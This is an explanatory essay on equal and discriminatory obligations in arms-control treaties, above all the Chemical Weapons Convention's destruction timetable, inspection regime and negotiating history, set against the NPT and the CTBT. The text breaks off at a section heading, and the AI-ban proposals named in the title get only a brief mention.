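# Equal obligations in arms control: the Chemical Weapons Convention, the nuclear test-ban treaty and proposals for a universal AI prohibition

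## What makes an arms-control treaty discriminatory?

Arms-control treaties are agreements between states to limit, destroy or never acquire particular weapons. A tiered treaty gives different classes of parties different rights or duties. The best-known example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which forbids nuclear weapons to all but five of its parties. In a nondiscriminatory treaty, the main duties are worded identically for every party. Examples include two treaties of the 1990s, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). Some recent proposals for a worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, follow the same design.

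The CWC aims to abolish chemical weapons. Its parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or use them, and must destroy any they hold. It opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997, binding the states that had ratified it. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, counts 193 parties. All declared stockpiles had been destroyed by July 2023. But in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, in November 2026, the British government warned that the norm against chemical weapons was under greater pressure than at any time since the signing.

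The CTBT forbids its parties to carry out any nuclear explosion, military or civilian. The UN General Assembly adopted the text on 10 September 1996. Since then, 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it, according to *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*, a notice from CTBTO, the body building the treaty's monitoring system. The treaty is still not in force because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

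### The two classes of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT dates from 1968, has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. Article IX(3), as published in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The article names no country, but only the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia later took), the United Kingdom, France and China had done so by then. Because the cut-off had passed before the treaty opened for signature, no other state could ever qualify. India, Pakistan and Israel, which Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists among the few states outside the treaty, could join only as non-nuclear-weapon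 states, which would require them to give up their weapons.

The treaty gives the two classes of state different obligations. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. They do not promise to stop making their own. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Article III requires only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities.

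Article VI, by contrast, binds all parties in the same words. Each undertakes to negotiate in good faith on an early end to the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty of general and complete disarmament. In practice this was the side of the bargain that fell to the five nuclear-weapon states, since only they had nuclear arsenals to give up. In return for renouncing the weapons, the other parties received this promise and, in Article IV, a right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. But Article VI requires only negotiation and sets no date for a result, whereas Article III gave the first non-nuclear-weapon parties 180 days to begin negotiating their safeguards agreements and eighteen months from the start of those talks to bring the agreements into force.

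Critics call the arrangement discriminatory because it makes a permanent difference in rights depend on a date, and because they think the five have done too little in return for what the others gave up. A commentary in InDepthNews names Austria, Brazil, Indonesia, Ireland, Mexico and South Africa among the states that have pressed the second point for decades. The commentary relies on the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion that the negotiations must lead to nuclear disarmament, and on the "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals that the five gave at the treaty's 2000 review conference. Yet the world's nine nuclear-armed states still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported by Geo News. The non-nuclear-weapon states also can no longer put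 pressure on the five by withholding renewal. Article X(2) provided for a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should last, and in May 1995 that conference extended it indefinitely.

Jean Pascal Zanders, in *NPT Article VI and BTWC Article IX*, compares the NPT's promise to negotiate with a clause in the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention that committed its parties to continue negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. That convention entered into force in 1975, but the CWC did not open for signature until 1993. In those eighteen years, several states bound by the promise continued to develop, produce or even use chemical weapons. The comparison supports the critics' view that such a clause does little to restrain states in the meantime, although a chemical weapons treaty did eventually follow.

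Some states had doubts about the NPT from the start. When the UN General Assembly voted on it in 1968, four states voted against and 21 abstained, including India, Brazil and Argentina, according to the roll-call the IAEA printed that year. France also abstained, although the treaty placed it in the favoured class of nuclear-weapon states, so the abstaining states cannot all have had the same complaint.

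In May 2026 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their five-yearly review, for the third time running. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blamed the five nuclear powers' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) also held them responsible for the lack of meaningful new steps, but it appears to attribute the breakdown itself to US insistence on references to Iran's nuclear programme. The grievance about disarmament is real and weakens the treaty, but it probably wasn't the only reason this conference failed.

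The tiers can also be defended. Five states already had nuclear weapons in 1968, and the realistic alternative to an unequal treaty may have been no treaty. A non-nuclear-weapon state also gains when its neighbours renounce the bomb, whether or not the five disarm. States that wanted an equal ban have since written the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids possession to every party. It has been in force since 2021, and 75 states have ratified it. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* that none of the nine nuclear-armed states planned to attend the treaty's first review conference, due to open on 30 November 2026.

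### Sovereign equality

Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members", but this principle does not by itself rule out a treaty like the NPT. Sovereign equality means that no state may legislate for another, so each must consent before a treaty binds it. A state that accepts worse terms than its neighbour, perhaps because it gets something else it wants, is still exercising its right to consent. The Charter itself has unequal terms. Article 2(2) requires all members to fulfil their Charter obligations in good faith, yet only the five permanent members of the Security Council have a veto there. The NPT also rests on consent. Article IX opens it to all states, and Article X allows any party, "in exercising its national sovereignty", to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its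 supreme interests. Critics can fairly argue from sovereign equality only that states are entitled to a reason for unequal terms, and to stay out if the reason does not persuade them.

### Equal rules and equal positions

A treaty that uses the same wording for every state may still treat states unequally. Formal equality means that the same rule applies to every state. The NPT's withdrawal clause is formally equal because every party has the same right to leave, but a nuclear-weapon state would leave with an arsenal and a non-nuclear-weapon state without one. Substantive equality means that the rule leaves states in comparable positions despite their different starting points. Under the CWC, for example, a state that once held a large chemical stockpile and a state that never held any should both end up with no chemical weapons.

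Different treatment can serve substantive equality. In the 1960s, some governments hoped to use peaceful nuclear explosions for large engineering works. Article V of the NPT promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of these explosions at the lowest possible charge, excluding research and development costs. The clause favours these states by name because they had renounced the devices. If equality required identical wording for every state, the clause would be discriminatory.

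Bans that apply to everyone differ in how they treat advantages that some states already have. An elimination ban, such as the CWC, obliges states to destroy what they possess. Zanders describes that convention as "going to zero and remaining at zero", with no exception for any state. A freeze, such as the CTBT, stops further development but lets states keep what they have already gained, so a state that tested for decades keeps its warheads and what it learned from the explosions. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) cites the head of the test-ban organisation as saying that the world has seen more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 but fewer than twelve in the past three decades. A few states therefore had nearly all the knowledge that testing can give before the ban opened for signature.

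A freeze lets the leading states keep their advantage, which makes it easier for them to accept but may make it seem unfair to others. An elimination ban requires the most from the states with the most to lose, so they may refuse it.

### Five places where inequality can enter

A treaty may be equal in one respect and unequal in another. It can treat states unequally in their duties; in what they may keep; in verification, its cost and access to technology; in their say in decisions; and in the condition for entry into force. The following sections compare the CWC, the CTBT and the AI proposals on these five points. The NPT is unequal, to some degree, on all of them.

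The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets different duties for nuclear-weapon states (Article I) and non-nuclear-weapon states (Article II). This kind of inequality is the easiest to find, because a reader needs only the text, and the easiest for drafters to remove, because they can write "each party" throughout.

It is harder to tell from a treaty's text what each state may keep. No article of the NPT explicitly permits the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their arsenals. They keep them because Article II does not apply to them and Article VI has no deadline. A treaty that does not divide states into classes can produce a similar result if it forbids only future acts, and the advantage it preserves may be knowledge as well as hardware. Inspectors can count warheads and watch their destruction, but a country that has tested weapons keeps what it learned from the tests.

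Under the NPT, the non-nuclear-weapon states carry nearly all of the burden of verification. Verification also affects access to technology. Article IV grants all parties the right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", but Article III(2) forbids them to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. The CWC draws similar complaints, though it has only one class of member. According to NTI, some states object that the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls on chemicals, restricts trade with CWC members in good standing. A state that pays its contributions late can also weaken inspection for everyone. In 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the CWC, was short of about 20 million euros in unpaid contributions, a quarter of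 its budget, and its director-general asked all divisions to pause operational work from 1 December, according to the Russian state agency TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*.

A treaty can discriminate by giving some parties more say in decisions than others. Under Article VIII(2) of the NPT, an amendment needs the support of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time. Each of the five can therefore always block a change to the terms that favour it, while other parties have a veto only when they sit on the board. The OPCW elects all 41 members of its Executive Council. In November 2026 Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council and once a declared holder of chemical weapons, failed to win a seat, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according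 to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. The result suggests that a state's rank outside the organisation does not guarantee it a place in the leadership.

A treaty's conditions for entry into force determine which states can block it. The NPT needed ratification by the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union, the United States and any forty other signatories. Any of the first three could have blocked the treaty alone, but France and China could not. The CTBT gives that power to 44 named states, several of which have no nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and North Korea are among the 44 and have never signed, but the test ban cannot enter into force without them, even for the 179 states that have ratified it.

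## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention require of each party?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has only one class of party, and nearly every duty in it begins with the words "Each State Party". The articles set out the duties, and three annexes add detail on chemicals, verification and the protection of confidential information. The annexes are as binding as the articles, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. No state may attach reservations to the articles, as the International Committee of the Red Cross explains in its factsheet *1993 Chemical Weapons Convention*, so none can join and opt out of a duty.

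### Article I: prohibition and destruction

Under Article I (NTI, *CWC Text Excerpts*), each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or use chemical weapons, or to transfer them to anyone. It also undertakes not to make military preparations for using them and not to help, encourage or induce anyone else to break the rules. Even a party that suffers a chemical attack may not respond with one. These obligations go well beyond the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to make and stockpile them, as Dorn and Scott (1995) point out in *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

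The rest of Article I deals mainly with existing weapons and facilities. Each party must destroy the chemical weapons it owns, any others in places under its jurisdiction or control, and any it abandoned on another party's territory. It must also destroy its chemical weapons production facilities. It may not use riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare.

The prohibitions apply equally to every party, but the duty to destroy affects only states that have something to destroy. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* (2024) lists eight possessor states: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. The other 185 parties accepted the same duty but had no stockpile to destroy. Under the NPT, by contrast, states without nuclear weapons have the heavier duties.

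### The general purpose criterion

Many poisons have ordinary uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but it was also used as a weapon at Ypres. In a Nobel lecture that Dorn and Scott quote, Philip Noel-Baker remembered the gas rolling over the trenches there. Banning chlorine outright would have deprived every party of a basic industrial chemical, but if the convention had banned only a list of substances that omitted chlorine, any party could have stockpiled it for war.

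Article II solves this problem by defining a weapon by its intended purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its action on life processes. Toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients that react to make them, count as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for one of four permitted kinds of purpose:

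- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on the chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The types and quantities of toxic chemicals must also fit the permitted purpose. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from the Indian authority that implements the convention, describes this condition as an objective safeguard against abuse of the test of intent. A government cannot justify a warehouse full of nerve agent by declaring that it is for medical research, because no medical research needs that much. The convention separately bans munitions and equipment specifically designed for chemical warfare, even when they are empty.

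This definition allows one rule to bind states with very different chemical industries, without special clauses for any of them. The chemicals a state may hold depend on its legitimate needs, so a country with hundreds of chemical plants may keep large stocks of dangerous substances that would be hard to justify in a country with none. Article VI confirms every party's right to make, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes.

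However, the rule is hard to verify because inspectors can measure the contents of a tank but cannot observe what a government intends to do with them. A large civilian chemical industry gives a dishonest government more places to hide a weapons programme and more plausible explanations for its purchases. The rule therefore treats states fairly in what it permits, but cheating is probably harder to detect in some states than in others.

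Article II's definition of a chemical weapon is useful because it covers substances the drafters never thought to list. In February 2026 five European governments announced that their investigations had found that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin originally found in a South and Central American frog. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains that chemists have made epibatidine in laboratories since the 1990s, while looking for new painkillers. They abandoned the research because the toxin was too dangerous. The director-general told the five governments that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon, whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. He relied on the Article II definition, which does not require a toxin to be on any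 list.

The same chemical can also be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. Police may use the tear gas CS against rioters at home, but an army may not use it against enemy troops. The OPCW has confirmed that several samples from the battlefield in Ukraine contained CS.

### Declarations and the closing of weapons factories

Under Article III, each party must submit a set of declarations within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it. The party must state whether it has chemical weapons, and if so where, what kinds and how many. It must also list any production facility it has had since 1 January 1946, any chemical weapons it has transferred or received since then, and the chemicals it holds for riot control. A state that never had a weapons programme must still declare that it has none, which gives the OPCW a formal statement to check later evidence against.

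Under Article IV, a possessor state must open its declared stockpile to inspectors and may then move the weapons only to a destruction facility. Under Article V, it must stop producing chemical weapons immediately, close each factory within 90 days and destroy it within ten years of the convention's entry into force.

Article V allows one exception. In "exceptional cases of compelling need", the conference of all parties may let a state convert a weapons factory to peaceful use, provided that the converted plant would be no easier to turn back into a weapons factory than any comparable civilian plant. This option matters only to states that built such factories. According to the OPCW background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), 14 states had 97 of these facilities between them, and five of those states converted a total of 23.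 Conversion let some former weapons producers keep usable buildings and equipment, but it also required continuing inspection. The OPCW was still inspecting converted facilities in Russia and Iraq during the winter of 2025–26.

### The order of destruction

States with chemical weapons could not destroy large stockpiles quickly, and none wanted to disarm while a rival kept its weapons. The convention therefore set a timetable, called the order of destruction, in Part IV(A) of its Verification Annex, which the OPCW's *A. Declarations* covers. The timetable divides weapons into three categories. Category 1 covers the most dangerous, such as those containing sarin or VX. Category 2 covers weapons that use other chemicals, such as phosgene, and Category 3 covers empty munitions and specialised equipment. States had to destroy Categories 2 and 3 in equal annual amounts within five years.

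For Category 1 weapons, the annex sets the minimum percentage of its stockpile that each possessor must have destroyed three, five, seven and ten years after the convention entered into force on 29 April 1997. The table applies these percentages to Russia's stockpile of 40,000 tonnes and Albania's of 16 tonnes, using the Arms Control Association's figures.

| Deadline | Minimum destroyed | From 40,000 tonnes | From 16 tonnes |
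|---|---|---|---|
| April 2000 (year 3) | 1% | 400 tonnes | 0.16 tonnes |
| April 2002 (year 5) | 20% | 8,000 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes |
| April 2004 (year 7) | 45% | 18,000 tonnes | 7.2 tonnes |
| April 2007 (year 10) | 100% | 40,000 tonnes | 16 tonnes |

If both states destroy exactly the minimum, the larger stockpile remains 2,500 times the size of the smaller one until the last phase. But the gap falls from 39,984 tonnes at the start to 21,991 after seven years and zero after ten. The annex bases the timetable on a principle of "levelling out", which probably refers to this narrowing gap.

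The annex lists states' interest in "undiminished security during the destruction period" among the considerations behind the timetable. Percentages served that interest because no state had to disarm first. If every possessor had been required to destroy 4,000 tonnes a year, the rate needed to clear the larger stockpile in ten years, the state with 16 tonnes would have had nothing left after two days, while the other kept almost everything. Alternatively, the treaty could have required the largest possessor to come down to the level of the smallest before anyone else began. That would have removed the biggest threat first, but it would have required one state to give up its advantage before the others had done anything.

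The destruction deadlines left the two states in unequal positions for a decade. After seven years, the larger possessor could still lawfully hold 22,000 tonnes, 1,375 times as much as the smaller one ever had. The schedule also left 55 percent of the destruction to the last three years. The first deadline required only 1 percent, partly because states needed time to build trust and learn how to destroy the weapons safely. In the last three years, the larger possessor had to destroy more than 7,300 tonnes a year, and the smaller one less than three.

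The annex forbids every state to dump weapons in water, bury them or burn them in open pits, and requires specially designed destruction facilities. A state with 16 tonnes needs such a facility just as a state with 40,000 tonnes does, so it probably pays more for each tonne it destroys.

The deadlines run from the convention's entry into force, so a state that joined later had less time. A possessor that joined in 2003, for example, would have had four years to finish. A state that joins after the ten-year period must destroy its weapons "as soon as possible", in an order that the OPCW's Executive Council decides. Any possessor could ask for more time, and nearly all later did, but the annex allows no extension beyond fifteen years after entry into force, whatever the size of the stockpile.

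### Inspection of civilian industry

The convention also has to prevent states from making new weapons, and chemical weapons can come from civilian plants. Article VI therefore requires every party to declare relevant chemicals and plants each year and to admit inspectors. The Annex on Chemicals sorts the substances of most concern into three lists, called schedules:

- Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, including nerve agents. States may keep only small quantities, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
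- Schedule 2 contains chemicals that can serve weapons production and have some legitimate uses, but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that can also serve weapons production but that industry makes in large commercial quantities.

Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look. The schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is, so a state cannot escape the ban by choosing an unlisted poison. Inspectors also visit "other chemical production facilities", which make no scheduled chemicals but may be able to produce material for weapons.

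Every party accepts this system, but it affects some much more than others. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025. Most of them, 130, were at "other chemical production facilities", ordinary factories that handled none of the listed chemicals, while 49 were at Schedule 2 plants, 11 at Schedule 1 facilities and 10 at Schedule 3 plants. Since 1997 the OPCW has conducted 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, which suggests that about a hundred parties may never have received one. These totals do not show how many inspections each country had, but inspectors choose sites from the declared plants, so countries with large chemical industries probably receive the most.

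Parties also differ in whether they have industrial activities to declare. By the deadline of 31 March 2026, 66 parties had reported relevant activities for the previous year and six had reported that they had none, according to a notice from the OPCW (2026). Others may have reported late, so at least 66 parties had plants to declare.

The difference in inspections between countries is easier to justify than the NPT's division of safeguards. A plant comes under inspection because of what it makes or could make, and a country that builds its first large chemical industry takes on the same duties as Germany or the United States. No country gains a permanent exemption because of what it had achieved by a certain date. The convention also protects industrial countries by requiring inspectors to avoid "undue intrusion" and guard confidential information. Article VIII gives these countries some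 extra influence by reserving, as a rule, a share of each region's seats on the Executive Council for the states with the most significant chemical industries. Africa, for example, has nine seats, three of which are reserved in this way. Dorn and Scott call such seats "quasi-permanent", though no state has a veto.

Article VII requires every party, even those with little industry, to make the prohibited activities a crime, including when its nationals commit them abroad, and to set up or designate a national authority to deal with the OPCW. The other measures a state needs depend on its weapons and its chemical industry, as the ICRC notes, so a small country may need few inspections.

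### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only the sites that states have declared. For suspected secret sites, Article IX lets every party request a short-notice challenge inspection of any facility or location in any other party's territory, solely to resolve questions about possible non-compliance. According to the OPCW, the suspected state has no right to refuse. Only the Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority, or at least 31 of its 41 members. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected one may take part in the decision, so even a powerful state would need 31 other members' votes to block an inspection on its own territory.

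The right to choose a site in another party's country for inspection is one of the most equal parts of the convention. Dorn and Scott point out that Iraq could in theory choose the Pentagon if Iraq and the United States were both parties, as they now are.

During the negotiations in the 1980s, the United States proposed an even stronger version, with inspections "anytime, anywhere". It and some other governments backed away when they considered what foreign inspectors might learn at their own secret sites. Under the resulting compromise, called "managed access", inspectors can go to any site but may have to negotiate with the host over which parts they can see. This limit applies to every party, though the states with the most military secrets are likely to benefit most.

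No party had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, so nobody knows whether a major power would honour its duty to accept one. The OPCW has practised the procedure only in exercises.

### The rule that possessors pay

Articles IV and V require each party to pay for destroying its own chemical weapons and production facilities. It must also pay for the inspectors who verify the work, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. The parties share the OPCW's other costs, including industry inspections, according to the United Nations scale of assessment, under which richer countries pay more.

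The rule that possessors pay to destroy their own chemical weapons is formally equal, but its cost falls on a handful of countries. The argument for the rule is that those countries chose to build the weapons, and that states which never had any should not have to pay for their neighbours' disarmament. In return for its money, a possessor gets only the security of living under the ban, which every other party gets without that expense. This may be fair to a rich state, given its past choices, but a poor one may be unable to pay.

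Syria is the clearest case of a party that needs help to eliminate what remains of a chemical weapons programme. Its new authorities inherited the programme, which the Assad government had kept secret, and have told the other parties that they lack the money and expertise to do the work alone. In March 2026 the OPCW's director-general agreed and called for collective action by Syria, the other parties and his own staff. Under Article IV, parties undertake to cooperate with states that request information or assistance on destruction methods, but the article does not guarantee that anyone else will pay.

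One clause can also reduce a possessor's costs if it has a separate disarmament agreement with another state. If the Executive Council finds the inspections under that agreement good enough, it limits the OPCW's role to complementary checks, and all parties share the cost of those checks. Any party may use the clause, but it benefits only states that have weapons to destroy and a partner willing to verify their destruction.

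### Abandoned weapons

The convention defines abandoned chemical weapons as those that a state left on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without the host state's consent. The state that left them must destroy them. Like the possessor-pays rule, this duty binds every party, but in practice Japan has the most to destroy, because its army left large quantities of chemical munitions in China at the end of the Second World War.

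By the end of January 2026, the OPCW had verified Japan's reported destruction of 149,378 of the 174,417 abandoned items declared in China, or about 86 percent. The total may still grow as teams find more weapons. An opinion article in a Chinese state newspaper, Global Times' *Abandoned chemical weapons in China*, gives an estimate of 330,000 shells buried in the Haerbaling area alone. According to the same article, the convention and a 1999 agreement between the two governments oblige Japan to provide all the money, technology, experts and facilities. China accuses Japan of repeated delay and warns that it may miss the current target of 2027, according to Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

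The abandoned weapons endanger people from both countries. In May 2026, shells ruptured during a disposal operation in Jilin province and contaminated the arms of two Japanese workers, according to Anadolu's *Japanese nationals injured during disposal of abandoned chemical weapons in China* (2026). The Global Times article describes a 2003 accident in Qiqihar, where builders dug up drums of mustard gas that poisoned 44 people, one of whom died. Japan has the duty to dispose of the weapons and bear the expense, which most people would think fair, but Chinese residents still face a risk they did not choose.

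The 1925 date also affects which state must act, even though the convention does not divide its parties into classes. A gas shell that a foreign army left in Belgium or France during the First World War counts as an "old chemical weapon" rather than an abandoned one, so the country where it lies is responsible for it, even if that country never made it. The OPCW still inspects old chemical weapons in Belgium, France, Germany and the United States.

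Each party may also choose not to apply the rules on declaration and destruction to weapons that were buried on its territory before 1977 and remain buried, or to weapons dumped at sea before 1985. Only the state where weapons are buried can make that choice about them, so Japan cannot use it to leave its shells buried in China. But a state that buried its own stocks at home or dumped them at sea before those dates may leave them there, while one that kept its weapons in storage had to pay to destroy them.

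## Why did the states with the largest chemical stockpiles accept the same ban as everyone else?

In the late 1980s only the United States and the Soviet Union admitted to having chemical weapons. The Soviet government declared about 50,000 agent tons, a measure that excludes the weight of the munitions. The size of the American stockpile was secret, but *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a United Nations guide to the negotiations, reports outside estimates of about 30,000 agent tons. Within a few years both governments had agreed to destroy their entire stockpiles. They may have done so because other states would not sign on unequal terms, or because they no longer much wanted the weapons.

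Governments proposed an equal duty to destroy chemical stockpiles before any of them proposed exceptions. In 1979 the two governments jointly told the negotiators in Geneva that every party should destroy its stockpile, or convert it to permitted uses, within ten years of the treaty taking effect. A paper that the United States submitted in the early 1980s also required each party to eliminate its stocks. The Conference on Disarmament, the body of about forty states that negotiated the treaty, wrote the same ten-year limit into its joint draft. France and then the United States tried to change that draft.

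### France's security stocks

In 1987 France proposed that every party be allowed to keep or build a "security stockpile" of 1,000 to 2,000 tons of chemical agent during the ten-year destruction period. A party could make these weapons at only one factory, open to international inspectors, but could store them at undeclared sites. It would have to destroy them in the last two years of the period.

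French diplomats worried that destroying equal tonnages each year would disarm countries with small arsenals long before the superpowers, and that these countries might therefore refuse to join. France considered two other remedies, either a Soviet-American cut before the treaty took effect or a faster one in its first five years, but did not expect the superpowers to agree to either.

The French plan was formally equal because it let even a state that had never made a chemical weapon build a stock, but this was also its main fault. If each of the 38 negotiating states other than the superpowers had built 1,000 tons, their combined 38,000 tons would have exceeded the estimated American stockpile. Soviet, Polish, Pakistani and other delegates objected, mainly on the grounds that the plan would legalise a build-up, spread the weapons to more countries and make verification harder.

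President François Mitterrand withdrew the proposal in September 1988 and told the UN General Assembly that France had no chemical weapons. He later said that France would not deprive itself of any type of weapon that other powers held, if it had the money and technology to make it. But he thought it unreasonable for France to keep producing chemical weapons after the others had stopped. An equal ban therefore seems to have been a real condition of France's agreement.

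### The Paris conference and the nuclear comparison

Iraq's repeated use of poison gas in its 1980–1988 war with Iran damaged the authority of the Geneva Protocol. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris to restore that authority. They condemned the use of chemical weapons and called for an early and comprehensive ban, but did not condemn Iraq by name. Governments had agreed beforehand not to turn the meeting into a tribunal, so that every important country would attend.

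Some Arab governments said in Paris that they could not renounce chemical weapons while Israel was allowed to keep nuclear ones. They were treating chemical weapons as a deterrent against nuclear attack. Most other countries rejected this link between chemical and nuclear disarmament because nuclear weapons are so much more destructive. Bernauer adds that attempts to negotiate over very different weapons together had never produced satisfactory results. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, all nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, were among those that blocked any mention of the link in the final document.

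The Arab governments had a point about equality. A chemical ban brings every party to zero in one kind of weapon but leaves some with nuclear weapons. A state without nuclear weapons that gives up its chemical arsenal loses whatever deterrent it had, while a nuclear-armed state keeps its main one. But the NPT sets no date for nuclear disarmament, so a chemical ban that had to wait for it might never have come.

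Delegates in Paris also disagreed about export controls on the ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons. Most non-aligned countries called these controls discriminatory, saying they could keep useful technology from developing countries and favoured states that already had the weapons. Two months later, Australia and the United States announced a conference in Canberra on the trade in weapons ingredients. Other governments responded coolly, and some might have boycotted it, so the organisers changed its purpose to supporting the global ban. In August 1989 the Group of 21, which represented non-aligned states in the Geneva talks, called a comprehensive ban the only "effective and non-discriminatory" answer to chemical weapons.

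Export controls were the obvious alternative to an equal treaty, and would have let the superpowers keep their own chemical weapons while making it harder for other countries to acquire any. The change of plan at Canberra suggests that the countries whose cooperation mattered would not accept export controls as a substitute for a ban.

### The American plan to keep 2 percent

On 25 September 1989 President George H. W. Bush put a plan to the UN General Assembly. It had three stages:

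- Before the convention was ready, the United States and the Soviet Union would begin to destroy more than 80 percent of their chemical weapons.
- Within eight years of the convention's entry into force, they would have destroyed 98 percent, provided that the Soviet Union had joined.
- They would destroy the last 2 percent by the end of the tenth year, but only if every state capable of making chemical weapons had signed.

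The last 2 percent probably came to between 500 and 800 agent tons. For comparison, the biochemist Matthew Meselson wrote at the time, in *We Can End the Threat of Poison Gas Now*, that the American stockpile in West Germany held about 450 tons of nerve gas in some 100,000 artillery shells, which the army considered enough for only a few days of warfare. The reserve would therefore have been little use in a long war against a large army, though it could still have done terrible harm in a smaller war.

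The reserve was meant to let the United States retaliate in kind if a state outside the treaty attacked it with gas, and to put pressure on states that were slow to join. American officials argued that if the superpowers destroyed all their chemical weapons before the convention took effect, other governments would have less reason to sign it.

Nobody had settled which states were "capable" of making chemical weapons. The word might have covered only countries with a weapons programme, or any country with a modern chemical industry. In his speech, Bush mentioned more than 20 nations that had poison gas or could produce it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Challenges Soviets to Cut Chemical Arms by 80%*. Meselson expected the United States to decide by its own "unilateral judgment" whether all the capable states had joined. A single country could then have preserved the reserve by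 staying out. A few states remain outside the convention, so the United States might still have its 2 percent.

The plan would have created two classes of state, much as the NPT does. The superpowers could have kept some weapons indefinitely, while the draft required every other possessor to destroy all its weapons within ten years. The NPT, however, defines its favoured class by a past date, whereas other states could in principle have ended the American reserve by joining the convention. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Thakur and Haru (2006) call the outcome the treaty avoided "chemical apartheid", in which a few countries legitimately hold weapons forbidden to the rest.

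Meselson's objection was more practical: governments would have to decide whether to ratify without knowing if the United States would ever disarm completely. Many would be reluctant to give up their own chemical option, and the reserve would give them an excuse to keep it. The plan was intended to bring every country into the treaty, but it could have encouraged some to stay out. The American argument about pressure was also weak, because a government that wanted chemical weapons out of fear of a neighbour was unlikely to give them up just to rid the United States of its last 500 tons.

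Bush's plan would have required faster cuts than the final convention. It would have left the superpowers with 2 percent of their stocks after eight years, while the convention allowed a possessor to hold 55 percent after seven. But only the convention set a date for reaching zero.

### The agreement of June 1990

The Soviet Union at first welcomed the plan but refused to make destruction of the last 2 percent depend on other countries. It proposed instead that the superpowers stop producing chemical weapons, renounce their use entirely, and destroy most or all of their stocks before the global treaty was complete. The United States would not stop production. When the two foreign ministers met in Moscow in February 1990, they still disagreed about whether the last 2 percent should depend on other countries.

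By June the Soviet government largely agreed. At their summit in Washington, Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that this would remove 80 percent of the American stockpile and at least 90 percent of the Soviet one. Each country would then cut its stock to 500 tons by the eighth year of the global convention. After that, according to a White House fact sheet, they would ask for a special conference to decide whether enough states had joined, and what happened to the remaining weapons would depend on that decision.

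The special conference was better than leaving the judgment to Washington, but the agreement still allowed a reserve. It treated the superpowers equally by letting each keep 500 tons, although the Soviet Union had to destroy more to reach that level. It gave no other state the same right. The Soviet Union sent the text to the Geneva negotiators on 12 June (Conference on Disarmament, *Letter dated 90/06/12 from the representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist*, 1990), but the other delegations did not take up the idea. The agreement never entered into force.

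### Bush drops the reserve

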